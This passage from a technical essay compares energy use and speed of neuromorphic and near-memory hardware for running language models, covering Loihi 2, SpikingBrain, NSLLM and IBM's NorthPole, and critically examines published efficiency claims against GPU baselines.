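hₜ = fₜ × hₜ₋₁ + (1 − fₜ) × cₜ

gₜ = W_g xₜ

oₜ = W_o (gₜ × τ(hₜ))

Here xₜ is a list of 1,024 numbers representing the current token, hₜ is the memory (another 1,024 numbers), and each W is a table of three-valued weights. The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and τ is a smooth curve that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. The steps marked × still require multiplication, but they multiply two lists entry by entry, so each takes 1,024 multiplications, compared with about a million for a full table.

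The third line updates the memory. When the "forget gate" f is 0.9, the unit keeps 90% of the old value and adds 10% of the new candidate c. After ten tokens at that setting, about 35% of the original value remains. Deeper layers have a minimum value for f, so they retain information for longer. *Reservoir Computing inspired Matrix Multiplication-free Language Model* (2025) writes this as f′ = γ + (1 − γ) × f. With γ at 0.9, the unit keeps at least 90% of its memory at every token. The last two lines control how much of the memory passes to the next layer.

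The gates in a standard gated recurrent unit also depend on the previous memory, through additional tables of weights. Zhu and colleagues removed those tables, which lets a GPU process a whole training text in parallel. The change also suits Loihi 2, because each neuron can store one number of the memory and update it in place.

### What the experiment found

Abreu and colleagues used a version of this model with 370 million parameters. They converted its arithmetic to whole numbers, replacing σ with a small lookup table, and checked the result on a GPU. With 16-bit signals, the average score on six language tests was 39.8%, compared with 39.6% for the original. With 8-bit signals, it fell to 35.4%.

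The model has 24 blocks, each with a recurrent unit and a second unit that mixes the 1,024 numbers. Abreu and colleagues put one block on each chip. They compared the system with two transformers on the Jetson and with two 370-million-parameter models on an H100. The table gives the ranges for texts of 500 to 16,000 tokens, with one user. Multiplying speed by energy per token gives the power.

| Hardware | Model | Tokens per second | Energy per token | Power |
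|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 Loihi 2 chips | MatMul-free, 370 million | 41.5 | 0.405 J | 17 W |
| Jetson Orin Nano | Alireo, 400 million | 13 to 15 | 0.72 to 1.2 J | 10 to 15 W |
| Jetson Orin Nano | Qwen2, 500 million | 13 to 15 | 0.79 to 1.2 J | 11 to 15 W |
| H100 | MatMul-free, 370 million | 13 to 14 | 9.8 to 10.1 J | 131 to 135 W |
| H100 | Transformer, 370 million | 21 to 23 | 5.5 to 8.2 J | 123 to 171 W |

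The Loihi system drew more power than the Jetson. It used less energy per token because it was almost three times as fast.

Abreu and colleagues call the Loihi figures preliminary estimates in their main text, but they report in their appendix that they measured the power of the 24-chip system directly. They had earlier estimated 0.059 joules per token by scaling up results from a single chip. The measured figure was nearly seven times higher. They expect further optimisation to bring it close to the estimate.

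Idle chips probably account for most of the 17 watts the system draws when generating text. When it reads a prompt, all 24 chips can work on different tokens at once, and it processes 6,632 tokens a second at 3.7 millijoules each, or about 25 watts. When it generates text, each token must pass through all 24 chips before the next can start, so only one chip is busy at a time. This makes generation 160 times slower than reading, yet it draws only a third less power.

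In Abreu and colleagues' formulas, doubling the number of blocks doubles both the number of chips drawing static power and the time each token takes, so the static energy per token quadruples. They expect larger models to scale well because the delay from communication between chips levels off after about five chips, but that doesn't reduce the power idle chips draw. Batching would use the idle chips, but it requires many users.

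The number of chips is a problem too. The 24 chips did not run the model's output layer, which scores 32,000 possible tokens. Abreu and colleagues found that this layer would need seven more chips. The full 370-million-parameter model would therefore need 31, and at that ratio an 8-billion-parameter model would need about 670, more than half of the chips in Hala Point. If each chip drew as much power as in the experiment, the total would be about 470 watts.

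### How fair the comparison is

The comparison also favors Loihi 2 because its model lacked the output layer, while the Jetson ran complete models. If the seven extra chips drew the same average power as the others, Loihi 2's energy use would rise from 0.405 to about 0.52 joules per token. The Jetson's best result, 0.72 joules, would then be only 1.4 times as high.

The Jetson models also used 16-bit weights, so quantization might have reduced their energy use. *SymbolicLight V2* (2026), which tests a different low-energy language model on a small computer board, uses a fairer baseline, an 8-bit version of a similar Qwen model.

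Even at 16 bits, the Jetson seems to have run well below its potential. By the formula for memory reads, reading 500 million weights from LPDDR5 memory should take about 0.06 joules, but Qwen2 used at least 0.79 joules per token. According to Nvidia's specifications, the board can read at least 68 gigabytes a second from memory. That is enough to read Qwen2's one gigabyte of weights 68 times a second, but Qwen2 generated only about 15 tokens a second.

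The H100 comparison is even less informative, because the GPU ran without batching and probably with inefficient software. It used about 10 joules per token on the MatMul-free model, while the H100 in Verma's test, also serving one user, used 4.03 joules per token on a model with 22 times as many parameters. Per parameter, the Loihi system used about twice as much energy per token as Verma's single-user H100. At a batch size of 64, Verma's H100 used less than a quarter of Loihi's energy per token, even though it ran a much larger model.

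Qwen2 also scored higher, averaging 51.1% on the six tests compared with 39.6% for the MatMul-free model. All six tests are multiple-choice, four with mostly four options and two with two, so guessing would score about 33%. The MatMul-free model was only about 6 points above chance, and Qwen2 about 18. Abreu and colleagues attribute the difference to Qwen2's training. This probably explains most of it, because an ordinary transformer of the same size in Zhu and colleagues' experiments scored only 41.1%. Zhu and colleagues also found that the gap between MatMul-free models and transformers narrowed as the models grew, up to 2.7 billion parameters. It is unknown whether the gap stays small in models hundreds of times larger.

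### Constant cost for long texts

The Loihi system used 0.405 joules per token whether the text was 500 or 16,000 tokens long. On the Jetson, energy per token rose by about half over the same range. A transformer has to read the stored keys for the whole text to generate each token, while the recurrent model reads and updates a fixed-size memory of about 25,000 numbers across all 24 blocks.

This advantage should last longer than the twofold energy saving, because better software or fewer bits per weight would reduce a transformer's energy use but not stop it from growing. But the advantage comes more from the model than from the chip, since the same model's energy use was also nearly constant on the H100. Loihi 2 helps by holding the memory inside its cores, so updating it moves little data.

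A fixed-size memory, however, cannot keep every detail as a text grows longer. A transformer can retrieve an exact name or number from thousands of tokens earlier, whereas a recurrent model can do so only if its memory still holds it. The six tests use short questions, so they do not measure how much this limits the MatMul-free model.

Loihi's energy advantage over the Jetson is smaller for prompt processing. With an 8,000-token prompt, Loihi used 3.7 millijoules per token, compared with 4.4 for Qwen2 on the Jetson. Loihi responded faster to short prompts, taking 99 milliseconds to produce its first token after a 500-token prompt, compared with 659 for Alireo on the Jetson.

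### Work since the experiment

The most direct follow-up is *Event-Driven Language Models with Sparse Neural Activity for Neuromorphic Hardware* (Richter, Lin and colleagues, 2026). The original model made little use of Loihi 2's ability to skip zeros, because few of its signals were exactly zero. Richter and colleagues trained it further with a threshold before each table of weights. Signals below the threshold became zero, and the training rewarded the model for producing more zeros. This removed 80% of the additions in the blocks, but the model's average score on a set of reasoning tests fell from 41.9% to 39.7%.

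They project that the sparse model would generate 224 tokens a second on Loihi 2 at 0.075 joules each, but they did not run it on the chip. They took Abreu and colleagues' measurements and assumed that the time for each block falls in proportion to the number of additions. Fixed delays, such as waiting for every core to finish a step, could make the real gain smaller. Their headline claims are 37 times the speed and a sixteenth of the power of an edge GPU. Both match their figures for reading a 500-token prompt, and the power claim actually compares energy per token. The projected power for generating text is still 17 watts.

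Measurements on neuromorphic hardware remain rare. Oh and Lee surveyed 17 papers on spiking transformers and language models from 2023 to 2026 and found none that reported one. Thirteen of the papers estimated energy use by multiplying the number of operations by the energy of simple arithmetic on an old chip, which leaves out static power and the energy needed to send spikes. In Oh and Lee's simulation, three of the published models would use at least 10 to 26 times their reported energy on a chip like Loihi 2. The simulator is rough and underestimated one real Loihi 2 measurement by a factor of at least 11.

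Loihi 2 has a much larger advantage in simulating nervous systems. *Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi* (2026) reports running a model of a worm's nervous system 1,211 times faster than a standard simulator on a Jetson, using less than a two-thousandth of the energy. Little of this advantage carries over to a language model, which sends many more signals and needs far more weights.

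*Intel's Tan looks past CPUs and GPUs* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, wants to spend the next 10 to 15 years building a new architecture to succeed today's processors. The architecture may be neuromorphic, and Tan's benchmark for it is the brain's power use of 20 watts.

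## SpikingBrain: converting existing language models to spikes

Abreu and colleagues designed a small model to suit Loihi 2. SpikingBrain, a project at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, instead recodes the internal signals of capable existing language models as spikes, so that an event-driven chip could run them using little energy. The converted models keep most of their ability, but the energy savings so far are theoretical or simulated, and the large speed-ups on GPUs do not come from spikes.

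### The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron

Most spiking networks use a simplified neuron called the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. It keeps a running total of its inputs, called the membrane potential, which gradually leaks away. When the total reaches a threshold, the neuron fires a spike and the total drops. Pan, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *SpikingBrain*, give the equations as:

vₜ₊₁ = λ × vₜ − V × sₜ + xₜ₊₁

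sₜ = 1 if vₜ ≥ V, otherwise 0

Here v is the potential, x is the input, λ is the fraction of the potential that survives each step, V is the threshold, and s indicates whether the neuron fired. Subtracting V after a spike is a "soft reset", which carries any excess into the next step. A "hard reset" returns the potential to a fixed value, usually zero, and discards the excess.

Suppose λ is 0.9, the threshold is 1, and the input is 0.4 at every step. The potential rises from 0.4 to 0.76 and then 1.084, so the neuron fires at the third step. The next value is 0.9 × 1.084 − 1 + 0.4, or about 0.38. The potential then climbs to 0.74 and 1.06, and the neuron fires again. It settles into one spike every three steps. An input of 0.8 produces two spikes every three steps, while an input of 0.05 never produces any, because the leak keeps the potential below 0.5. The firing rate therefore roughly indicates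 the size of the input.

Large models built from these neurons are hard to train. A training algorithm calculates how a slight change in each weight would change the error. But a spike is all or nothing, so a slight change usually has no effect on it, and the calculation doesn't show which way to adjust the weight. A common remedy is a surrogate gradient, which treats the abrupt threshold as a slope during training. Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) note in *Spike-driven Large Language Model* that this typically makes training expensive.

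The reset also forces a GPU to work through the steps in order rather than all at once, because whether a neuron fires at one step affects its potential at the next. A fixed threshold can leave many neurons silent and others firing too much. A spike also carries only one bit, so sending a precise number takes many steps. *SpikingMamba* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) lists an earlier model, SpikingBERT, that repeats its computation 125 times per token despite having only 50 million parameters. The largest model in that list trained directly with spikes, SpikeGPT, has 216 million.

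### Turning multiplications into additions

SpikingBrain avoids most of these problems by simplifying the neuron. Pan and colleagues removed the leak and made the threshold adapt to the size of the signals. Without a leak, a neuron whose potential is 5.3 times its threshold fires five times and has 0.3 of the threshold left over. A GPU can therefore get the number of spikes by dividing the potential by the threshold and rounding, without simulating each step.

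During training, the model uses each spike count as a whole number, which an event-driven chip would later expand into separate spikes. If the count is 5 and the weight is w, the GPU calculates 5 × w, while the chip adds w five times and gets the same answer. At each step, every input is either 1 or 0, so the chip adds the weights of the inputs that fired and ignores the rest. For example, if the weights are 0.2, −0.5 and 0.7, spikes on the first and third inputs give 0.2 + 0.7 = 0.9.

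Plain counting needs many spikes. Xu and colleagues converted Meta's Llama 2 7B with 4-bit counts, which range from 0 to 15 and so need 15 steps. In one set of layers, the average count was 7.52, so about half of all possible spikes occurred. Allowing negative spikes cut the steps to 8 and the average count to 1.78, because the most common values, near the middle of the range, then needed few or no spikes. Alternatively, setting weaker signals to zero reduced the average to 0.97.

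SpikingBrain 2.0 can use a more compact code, which assigns one step to each binary digit. The number 100 is 1100100 in binary, so it takes three spikes, worth 64, 32 and 4, spread over seven steps. The chip shifts each weight by the right number of places before adding it. Pan, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) report in *SpikingBrain2.0* that 64.31% of the possible spikes are absent. An average of 2.5 additions therefore replaces each multiplication.

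With any of these codes, the spiking model gives the same answers as an ordinary model whose signals have been quantized to the same whole numbers. Converting to spikes therefore reduces accuracy no more than quantization alone does, and is only worthwhile if spikes use less energy than ordinary low-precision arithmetic.

### SpikingBrain 1.0 and 2.0

The first version, released in 2025, has a 7-billion-parameter model and a mixture-of-experts model with 76 billion parameters, about 12 billion of them active. Pan and colleagues made both from Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They created the larger model's experts by copying blocks of the original network. They then used hundreds of GPUs from the Chinese company MetaX to train the models further on about 150 billion tokens, which they estimate is about 2% of the data needed to train a comparable model from scratch.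 In these models, 69.15% of the possible spikes do not occur.

Version 2.0 followed in April 2026. It has 5 billion parameters, is built from Qwen3-4B, and needed much less retraining. Pan and colleagues changed the attention in 35 of the model's 36 layers. To decide which layers could tolerate the largest change, they replaced one layer at a time and tested all 36 resulting models. They gave 26 layers a form of linear attention, which summarises earlier text in a memory of fixed size. Nine layers that were more sensitive to replacement select relevant blocks of earlier text and read them without summarising, and the last layer still reads all earlier text.

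The new parts started with random values, so the converted model performed very badly at first. Pan and colleagues repaired it by distillation, training it to reproduce the original model's outputs. After 3 billion tokens, it had recovered 96% of the original's score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test. Training on another 11 billion tokens restored much of its ability to handle long texts, and the team then fine-tuned it on example answers. Converting the language model took 4,656 GPU-hours on Nvidia A100s, and converting a version that also handles images took 1,977. Both conversions together would take about nine days on 32 GPUs.

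Before fine-tuning, SpikingBrain 2.0 averaged 66.3 on eight tests, which is 95% of the 69.6 averaged by Qwen3-4B, the model it was converted from. Quantizing it to the 8-bit numbers that the spikes represent lowered its average on another set of tests by 0.7%.

A conversion that preserves 95% of average performance can still lose much of a model's ability on some difficult tasks. On RULER, which tests the use of long texts, version 2.0 scored 50.9 and Qwen3-4B scored 62.3. On the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong high-school students, the reasoning version of 2.0 got 23% of the problems right, while Qwen's reasoning version got 73%. Further distillation raised version 2.0's score to 43%. Pan and colleagues attribute the remaining gap mainly to a shortage of sufficiently hard training problems, which is plausible.

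### Which savings come from spikes

SpikingBrain's best-known result is its speed on very long texts. Version 1.0's 7-billion-parameter model produces its first token over 100 times faster than an ordinary transformer when the prompt has 4 million tokens. Version 2.0 is about 10 times faster than Qwen3-4B on 32 H100 GPUs. These gains come from the attention design. Full attention compares every token with all earlier ones, so doubling the prompt roughly quadruples that work, whereas with linear attention the work only doubles. The GPUs in these tests processed ordinary numbers rather than spikes.

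The attention design does little to speed up generation for shorter texts. On eight A100 GPUs with a 128,000-token prompt, version 2.0 took 9.0 milliseconds to generate each token after the first, while Qwen3-4B took 6.3. With a 512,000-token prompt, version 2.0 was slightly faster than Qwen3-4B.

The claim that version 1.0 cuts energy use more than 40-fold does concern spikes, but it is a theoretical estimate that compares spike additions with multiplications of 16-bit floating-point numbers. An ordinary model could get part of the same saving by switching to whole numbers stored in fewer bits.

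Version 2.0 uses a better baseline, a conventional 8-bit circuit. Pan and colleagues designed a circuit that multiplies 8-bit numbers by expanding them into spikes. In simulations using real signals from the model, the spiking circuit drew 161 milliwatts at a clock speed of 250 megahertz, 48% less than the conventional circuit's 310. At 500 megahertz it drew 317 milliwatts, 46.5% less than the conventional circuit's 593. It also took up 71% less silicon.

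However, these figures are for power, and Pan and colleagues do not report how many multiplications each circuit completes per second. The spiking circuit receives its inputs one bit at a time over seven steps. If it needs seven clock cycles for work that the conventional circuit finishes in one, it would use about 3.7 times as much energy at 500 megahertz, despite drawing about half the power.

The simulation also covers only a matrix-multiplication block, not a whole computer. In the earlier worked example of a model serving one user, halving the energy of the arithmetic would save only about 3% of the total, because memory reads use nearly all the energy. Spikes could save more if they let the chip skip reading some weights, but it can skip a weight only when that weight's input has no spikes at any of the seven steps. That is probably uncommon, since inputs average 2.5 spikes each.

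### NSLLM on a programmable chip

NSLLM, another spiking language model, has run on physical hardware. *Neuromorphic spike-based large language model* (2025) describes a 1.5-billion-parameter version running on the VCK190 board. The board has a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits engineers can rewire after manufacture. The model generated 161.8 tokens a second with a dynamic power of 13.849 watts, or about 86 millijoules per token.

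Dynamic power is the power that circuits use when they switch between 0 and 1. It excludes static power, and each watt of static power would add about 6 millijoules per token. This could be a large omission, since static power made up most of the measured total on Loihi 2.

The paper reports that NSLLM ran with 19.8 times the energy efficiency and 2.2 times the speed of an A800, a version of Nvidia's A100 for the Chinese market. These ratios imply that the A800 used about 1.7 joules per token. Per parameter, that is more than twice what Verma's H100 used when serving one user, so the A800 was probably running inefficiently. With a batch size of 64, Verma's H100 used 91 millijoules per token, including static power. That is about the same as NSLLM, but the H100 was running a model five times as large.

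NSLLM also combines spikes with quantization, sparsity and a design that avoids matrix multiplication, so the comparison with the A800 does not isolate the saving due to the spikes.

### Do spikes save energy compared with quantization?

Arguments for spiking models often rely on energy estimates made by counting arithmetic operations. Xu and colleagues estimate that their spiking version of Llama 2 7B uses 0.67 joules for a computation that takes 3.97 joules in a 4-bit version of the same model. The spiking version averaged 66.4% on six tests, compared with 59.7% for the 4-bit version. They estimate that suppressing spikes more strongly increases the energy saving to up to 13-fold.

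Xu and colleagues estimate energy use by multiplying the number of operations by an assumed energy for each one, which is 4.6 picojoules for a multiplication plus an addition and 0.9 picojoules for an addition alone. After adjusting for the number of bits, they count 0.86 trillion operations for the 4-bit model and 0.75 trillion for the spiking one. Nearly all of the estimated saving therefore comes from the assumption that an addition alone uses a fifth as much energy as a multiplication plus an addition. That ratio is right for 32-bit numbers on an old chip, but multiplying 4-bit numbers takes much simpler circuits. The estimate also leaves out the energy used by memory.

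Spiking networks can lose their energy advantage when memory access is counted. *STEP* (2025), a benchmark of spiking transformers, assumes that fetching a single bit from a large on-chip memory takes 3.12 picojoules, over three times the energy of an addition. Its spiking transformer used slightly less energy for arithmetic than a quantized one, but more in total. An earlier study, *Joint A-SNN* (2023), also found that spiking networks use more energy to move data, because they update their membrane potentials at every step. It still found that they used less energy overall, but it assumed 4.6 picojoules for each of the ordinary network's operations, with no reduction for quantization.

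The most detailed critique is *Reconsidering the Energy Efficiency of Spiking Neural Networks Inference from Analytical Perspectives* (Yan, Bai and colleagues, 2024). It pairs each spiking network with a quantized "twin" that has the same structure and weights and can represent the same number of signal levels. For example, a neuron that counts spikes over 15 steps can send 16 different values, which an ordinary network can send as a single 4-bit number. The paper then estimates the energy used for arithmetic, reading weights and moving signals around the chip.

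For a small language model that classified film reviews as positive or negative, they recorded how often the neurons fired and calculated the following:

| Steps in the spiking network | Bits in its quantized twin | Share of possible spikes that occurred | Spiking network's energy relative to its twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 43% | 1.0 times |
| 3 | 2 | 34% | 1.5 times |
| 7 | 3 | 32% | 2.3 times |
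| 15 | 4 | 30% | 3.8 times |

The energy ratio is close to the number of steps divided by the number of bits. A spiking version of Llama 2 7B with 15 steps also used 3.8 times as much energy as its non-spiking counterpart on a batch of 64 short texts.

Yan and colleagues estimate that a typical spiking network with five steps saves energy only if fewer than 5.7% of the possible spikes occur. Language models are far above that threshold. About 22% of possible spikes occurred in Xu and colleagues' main version of Llama 2 7B, which uses eight steps, and 36% in SpikingBrain 2.0.

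The threshold depends heavily on the hardware. Each spike needs an address to reach the right neurons, which takes extra energy. Based on Intel's first Loihi chip, Yan and colleagues assume that sending a bit as a spike takes 12 times as much energy as sending it in a regular stream. On that assumption, the spiking network used less energy in only one of 12 image-recognition cases. It used less in 11 cases when they assumed four times the energy per bit, and in all 12 when they assumed equal energy. When the timing of a single spike represented each number, instead of a count of spikes, the spiking network used less energy in seven of the 12 cases, even at 12 times the energy per bit.

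A simulation in *Spike-Aware Gradient-Based Mixed-Precision Quantization of Spiking Neural Networks for Vision Applications* (2026) fits this pattern. It compared LoAS, a chip design for spiking networks, with SparTen, a similar design for ordinary ones, on small image-recognition networks. LoAS used 2.6 to 4.5 times less energy, with the largest savings at four steps. Yan and colleagues list LoAS among the designs that reduce the energy needed to send spikes. *Towards an Expressivity-Normalized Energy-Demand Comparison of ANNs, RNNs, and SNNs* (2026) matches networks by the complexity of the functions they can represent, and also finds that spikes save energy only under certain conditions.

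Supporters of spikes, including Huang and colleagues, reply that a quantized network uses less energy for each multiplication but still performs all of them, while a spiking chip skips the silent inputs. *BiSpikCLM* (2026) adds that this benefit would be hard to match with quantized networks. *All in one timestep* (2025) also attributes the advantage of spikes on digital chips mainly to skipped work rather than to replacing multiplications with additions. But ordinary networks can skip work too. In Yan and colleagues' film-review test, 40 to 52% of the quantized twin's signals were zero. Richter and colleagues' sparse version of the Loihi 2 model, which uses whole-number signals instead of spikes, also skips most of its additions.

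SpikingBrain 2.0 avoids part of Yan and colleagues' criticism because its binary code represents values from −127 to 127 in only seven steps, instead of the 127 that counting would need. However, engineers already build ordinary quantized hardware that processes numbers one binary digit at a time and skips the zeros. This is called bit-serial arithmetic, and SpikingBrain 2.0's circuit works in much the same way. Its simulated saving is therefore better evidence for bit-serial arithmetic than for spikes.

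### Abilities inherited from GPU training

All these large spiking models got their abilities from training on GPUs. SpikingBrain started from Qwen, Xu and colleagues converted Llama and Qwen models, and NSLLM's method also converts existing language models. Huang and colleagues distilled their 1.3-billion-parameter SpikingMamba from the non-spiking model Mamba2, and its accuracy was initially 4.8 percentage points lower than Mamba2's. *BiSpikCLM* describes its 1.3-billion-parameter model as the first of its kind trained from scratch, but its training also uses distillation.

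Converting an existing model takes far less training than building one from scratch. SpikingBrain 2.0 needed 14 billion tokens before fine-tuning, less than a thousandth of the 15.6 trillion that Meta used for Llama 3.1. Anyone with a few dozen GPUs and an openly released model could attempt something similar. But making a more capable spiking model this way requires someone to train a more capable ordinary model first. Training a capable model on low-power hardware is a separate, harder problem.

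## IBM's NorthPole: keeping the weights next to the arithmetic

Reading the weights is the largest use of energy when running a language model for one user, and spikes do little to reduce it. IBM's NorthPole chip doesn't use spikes and instead keeps all of a model's weights in memory beside the arithmetic circuits. In 2024, 16 cards with one chip each ran a 3-billion-parameter model at about 24 millijoules per token. But the design needs a lot of silicon. With as many cards per parameter as IBM's later 8-billion-parameter system, a trillion-parameter model would need about 10,500 cards.

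### From TrueNorth to NorthPole

NorthPole's predecessor, TrueNorth, was a spiking chip that IBM demonstrated in 2014. According to *Low-Power Neuromorphic Hardware for Signal Processing Applications* (2019), it has 4,096 cores, each with its own small memory and 256 leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. In total, it has about a million neurons and 256 million synapses. *BayesianSpikeFusion* reports that the chip drew 63 milliwatts while recognising small video images at 30 frames a second. Its power use was low partly because it updated its neurons only 1,000 times a second. Each synaptic event used 26 picojoules, at least 13 times the estimate for the brain.

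TrueNorth was badly suited to language models. Its synapses were either on or off, with only a few possible strengths, and each neuron accepted at most 256 inputs, while a unit in an 8-billion-parameter model can have 4,096 or more.

Dharmendra Modha, who founded IBM's brain-inspired computing project in 2004, had the first idea for NorthPole in 2015. His main motivation, according to *NorthPole* (Modha, 2023), was to cut TrueNorth's capital cost. The brain has many slow neurons, each permanently wired to its own synapses. Modha argues that copying this arrangement wastes silicon, which is better suited to fewer, faster units. NorthPole therefore reuses its arithmetic circuits, and the weights for each new computation travel to them over a network within the chip.

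NorthPole's cores follow a fixed schedule set by a clock, so the chip is not event-driven. The trade publication The Next Platform found that the cores do ordinary matrix arithmetic and thought the chip had more in common with conventional AI accelerators than with TrueNorth. Modha (2025), in *PNAS*, describes the team as driven "not so much by neuroscience" as by the architecture's mathematical potential. Neither chip can train a model. TrueNorth's synapses cannot change while it runs, according to *Memory and information processing in neuromorphic systems* (2015), and IBM designed NorthPole only for inference.

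NorthPole was very energy-efficient on networks small enough to fit on one chip. In a standard image-recognition test, it processed 25 times as many images per joule as a GPU made with a similar 12-nanometre process, according to *Neural inference at the frontier of energy, space, and time* (2023). The Next Platform puts its advantage over the H100, which is made with a much newer process, at five times. In *Neural Inference at the Frontier of Energy, Space, and Time*, Akopyan (2024) shows one chip detecting objects in video from two cameras on less than 5 watts.

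### Splitting a language model across cards

NorthPole has 256 cores in a 16-by-16 grid. Each core has 0.75 megabytes of SRAM, for a total of 192 megabytes, and another 32 megabytes hold data entering or leaving the chip. The chip has no external memory, so a model too large for one chip must be divided among several.

In *Breakthrough low-latency, high-energy-efficiency LLM inference performance using NorthPole*, Appuswamy, Debole and colleagues (2024) put each of a model's 14 layers on its own card and spread the output layer over two more. Judging by the model's dimensions, each layer has about 218 million weights, which take up 109 megabytes at 4 bits each. The key-value cache for 28 users, with up to 2,048 tokens each, takes another 59 megabytes per layer. Together they use about 168 of the card's 192 megabytes of memory, which explains why the system could not serve many more users.

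The cards work like an assembly line. When a card finishes its layer for one pair of users, it sends the next card a list of 4,096 numbers for each user and starts on the next pair. Each list takes up only about 2 kilobytes. With 28 users in 14 pairs, nearly all the cards stay busy.

The system generated 28,356 tokens a second. Each card drew 42 watts, so the 16 cards drew 672 watts and used 24 millijoules per token. Fetching the same weights once from high-bandwidth memory would take 48 millijoules by the formula for memory reads, before any arithmetic, although a GPU can use one fetch to generate tokens for several users.

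The 24-millijoule figure excludes the server that holds the cards. A server in IBM's later rack draws 615 watts when idle, and including that would nearly double the figure. The model was also weak, solving only 29% of a set of Python exercises with ten attempts at each, compared with 30% for the 16-bit original.

### The 72.7-fold and 46.9-fold claims

IBM claims that NorthPole is 72.7 times as energy-efficient as one GPU and has 46.9 times lower latency, the time a user waits for each token, than a different GPU. The table shows Appuswamy and colleagues' results for the same 3-billion-parameter model, with energy calculated from their power and speed figures.

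| Hardware | Users at once | Wait per token | Energy per token | NorthPole's energy advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 NorthPole cards | 28 | 0.99 ms | 24 mJ | – |
| H100 | 1 | 2.46 ms | 1,724 mJ | 72.7 times |
| H100 | 16 | 4.78 ms | 209 mJ | 8.8 times |
| L4 | 1 | 9.26 ms | 667 mJ | 28 times |
| L4 | 64 | 46.34 ms | 52 mJ | 2.2 times |

The energy claim compares NorthPole serving 28 users with an H100 serving one, so much of the difference comes from batching. With 16 users on the H100, NorthPole's energy advantage shrinks to 8.8 times. The latency claim compares NorthPole with an L4, a small 72-watt GPU, serving 64 users. NorthPole's energy advantage there is only 2.2 times.

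Appuswamy and colleagues could not measure how GPU power changed with batch size, so they used a single figure for each GPU, which they acknowledge may understate the GPUs' efficiency. For the H100 they used its full 700 watts, whereas Verma's H100 drew 288 watts even with 64 users. At 288 watts, NorthPole's 72.7-fold advantage in energy efficiency would fall to about 30-fold. NorthPole also processed 4-bit signals while the GPUs processed 16-bit ones, though Appuswamy and colleagues consider this less important than NorthPole's fast memory. NorthPole had a disadvantage too, because its manufacturing process was older than that of any GPU in the comparison.

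The comparison leaves out NorthPole with a single user, the case that matters most for a personal machine. Each token would still have to pass through all the cards, leaving most of them idle, as on Loihi 2. If the cards drew the same power as before and ran no faster, they would use 0.66 joules per token, almost exactly what an L4 uses with one user. NorthPole would be about nine times as fast, but it would draw 672 watts instead of 72. Its actual energy use would probably be somewhat lower, since idle cards draw less.

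### A rack for 8 billion parameters

In November 2025, IBM described a full rack of 288 cards in 18 servers. It weighs 730 kilograms, draws about 30 kilowatts and needs only air cooling. In *A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration*, DeBole, Appuswamy and colleagues (2025) used the rack to run Granite 3.3, an open IBM model with 8 billion parameters. Each of the model's 40 layers takes two cards and the output layer takes four, 84 in total. The rack can hold three copies of the model, each serving 28 users.

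The model has 4-bit weights and 8-bit signals. It averaged 56.8 on 19 tests, compared with 56.4 for the 16-bit original. Recovering the accuracy lost to quantization took up to two weeks of further training on eight H100s.

DeBole and colleagues measured 10.0 kilowatts for one copy of the model, including servers, and extrapolated the 30 kilowatts from that. One copy generates 10,341 tokens a second, so it uses about 0.97 joules per token. This is 40 times the 2024 figure, for a model less than three times as large. Counting whole servers accounts for nearly a factor of three, if the cards again drew 42 watts each. The rest comes from the larger model needing five times as many cards but generating tokens at about a third of the rate. The larger model's assembly line has about 80 stages, and 28 users are too few to keep them all busy.

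A GPU can use less energy per token than NorthPole. Verma's H100 used 0.29 joules per token on a model of the same size with 16 users. Even if the rest of the server doubled that, the total would still be lower than NorthPole's. The NorthPole rack's strength is speed. Each user gets a token every 2.8 milliseconds, or about 357 a second.

IBM has always described NorthPole as a research prototype. In *False Positives and False Negatives*, Modha (2026) counts it among three chips that worked the first time IBM manufactured them. Since August 2026, Modha's website has listed a new job as founder of a startup that has not disclosed its business.

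### Scaling to a trillion parameters

At 84 cards for 8 billion parameters, a trillion-parameter model would need 10,500 cards, which would fill 37 racks weighing about 27 tonnes. The cards alone would draw about 440 kilowatts at 42 watts each. Including the servers, the racks average 104 watts per card, so the total would be 1.1 megawatts.

This is probably too pessimistic, because the 8-billion-parameter system's 84 cards have 16 gigabytes of core memory and its 4-bit weights need only 4. Much of the rest is for users' caches, which need not grow in proportion to the weights. DeBole and colleagues calculate that a 120-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model from OpenAI would need 440 cards, far fewer per parameter. The table scales both card counts to a trillion parameters.

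| Basis for scaling | Cards | Power, cards only | Power, with servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-billion-parameter Granite | 10,500 | 440 kW | 1,090 kW |
| 120-billion-parameter mixture of experts | 3,700 | 154 kW | 380 kW |
| 4-bit weights only, with no cache | 2,600 | 109 kW | 270 kW |

Even the lowest figure is thousands of times the brain's power. A single card draws twice as much power as the brain and holds less than half a billion 4-bit weights. Storing just the weights of a current model as large as Kimi K3 would take about 7,300 cards.

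Such a machine could still use little energy per token if enough people shared it. With 64 users in the 2024 test, NorthPole used less than half as much energy per token as the L4, but its 16 chips had 352 billion transistors in total, compared with the L4's 36 billion. The extra silicon is reasonable for a data centre, which also gets 20 times as many tokens a second, but not for someone who wants a small machine, and a cluster of thousands of cards would also be hard to hide.

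### Why on-chip memory takes up so much room

SRAM usually needs six transistors to store one bit, while DRAM needs one transistor and a capacitor. At six transistors per bit, NorthPole's 224 megabytes would use about 11 billion, half the chip's total. Akopyan describes the chip as already the largest that the manufacturing process allows, so IBM could not have enlarged it to add memory. By comparison, one 48-gigabyte stack of HBM4 holds as much as the core memory of 250 NorthPole chips.

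Using 2-bit weights, which NorthPole already supports, would halve the space the weights take up, but DeBole and colleagues note that higher precision makes it easier to match the original model's accuracy. Storing weights in denser analog memory cells is another possibility.

Newer manufacturing processes should help too, though slowly. In June 2026, IBM (2026) announced a process that stacks transistors and gives "40 percent scaling in SRAM", with production expected in five years at the earliest. If the scaling means that each memory cell takes up 40% less area, a chip of the same size could hold about 1.7 times as much. Combined with 2-bit weights, this would cut the number of chips by a factor of 3.3, but Kimi K3 would still need more than 2,000.

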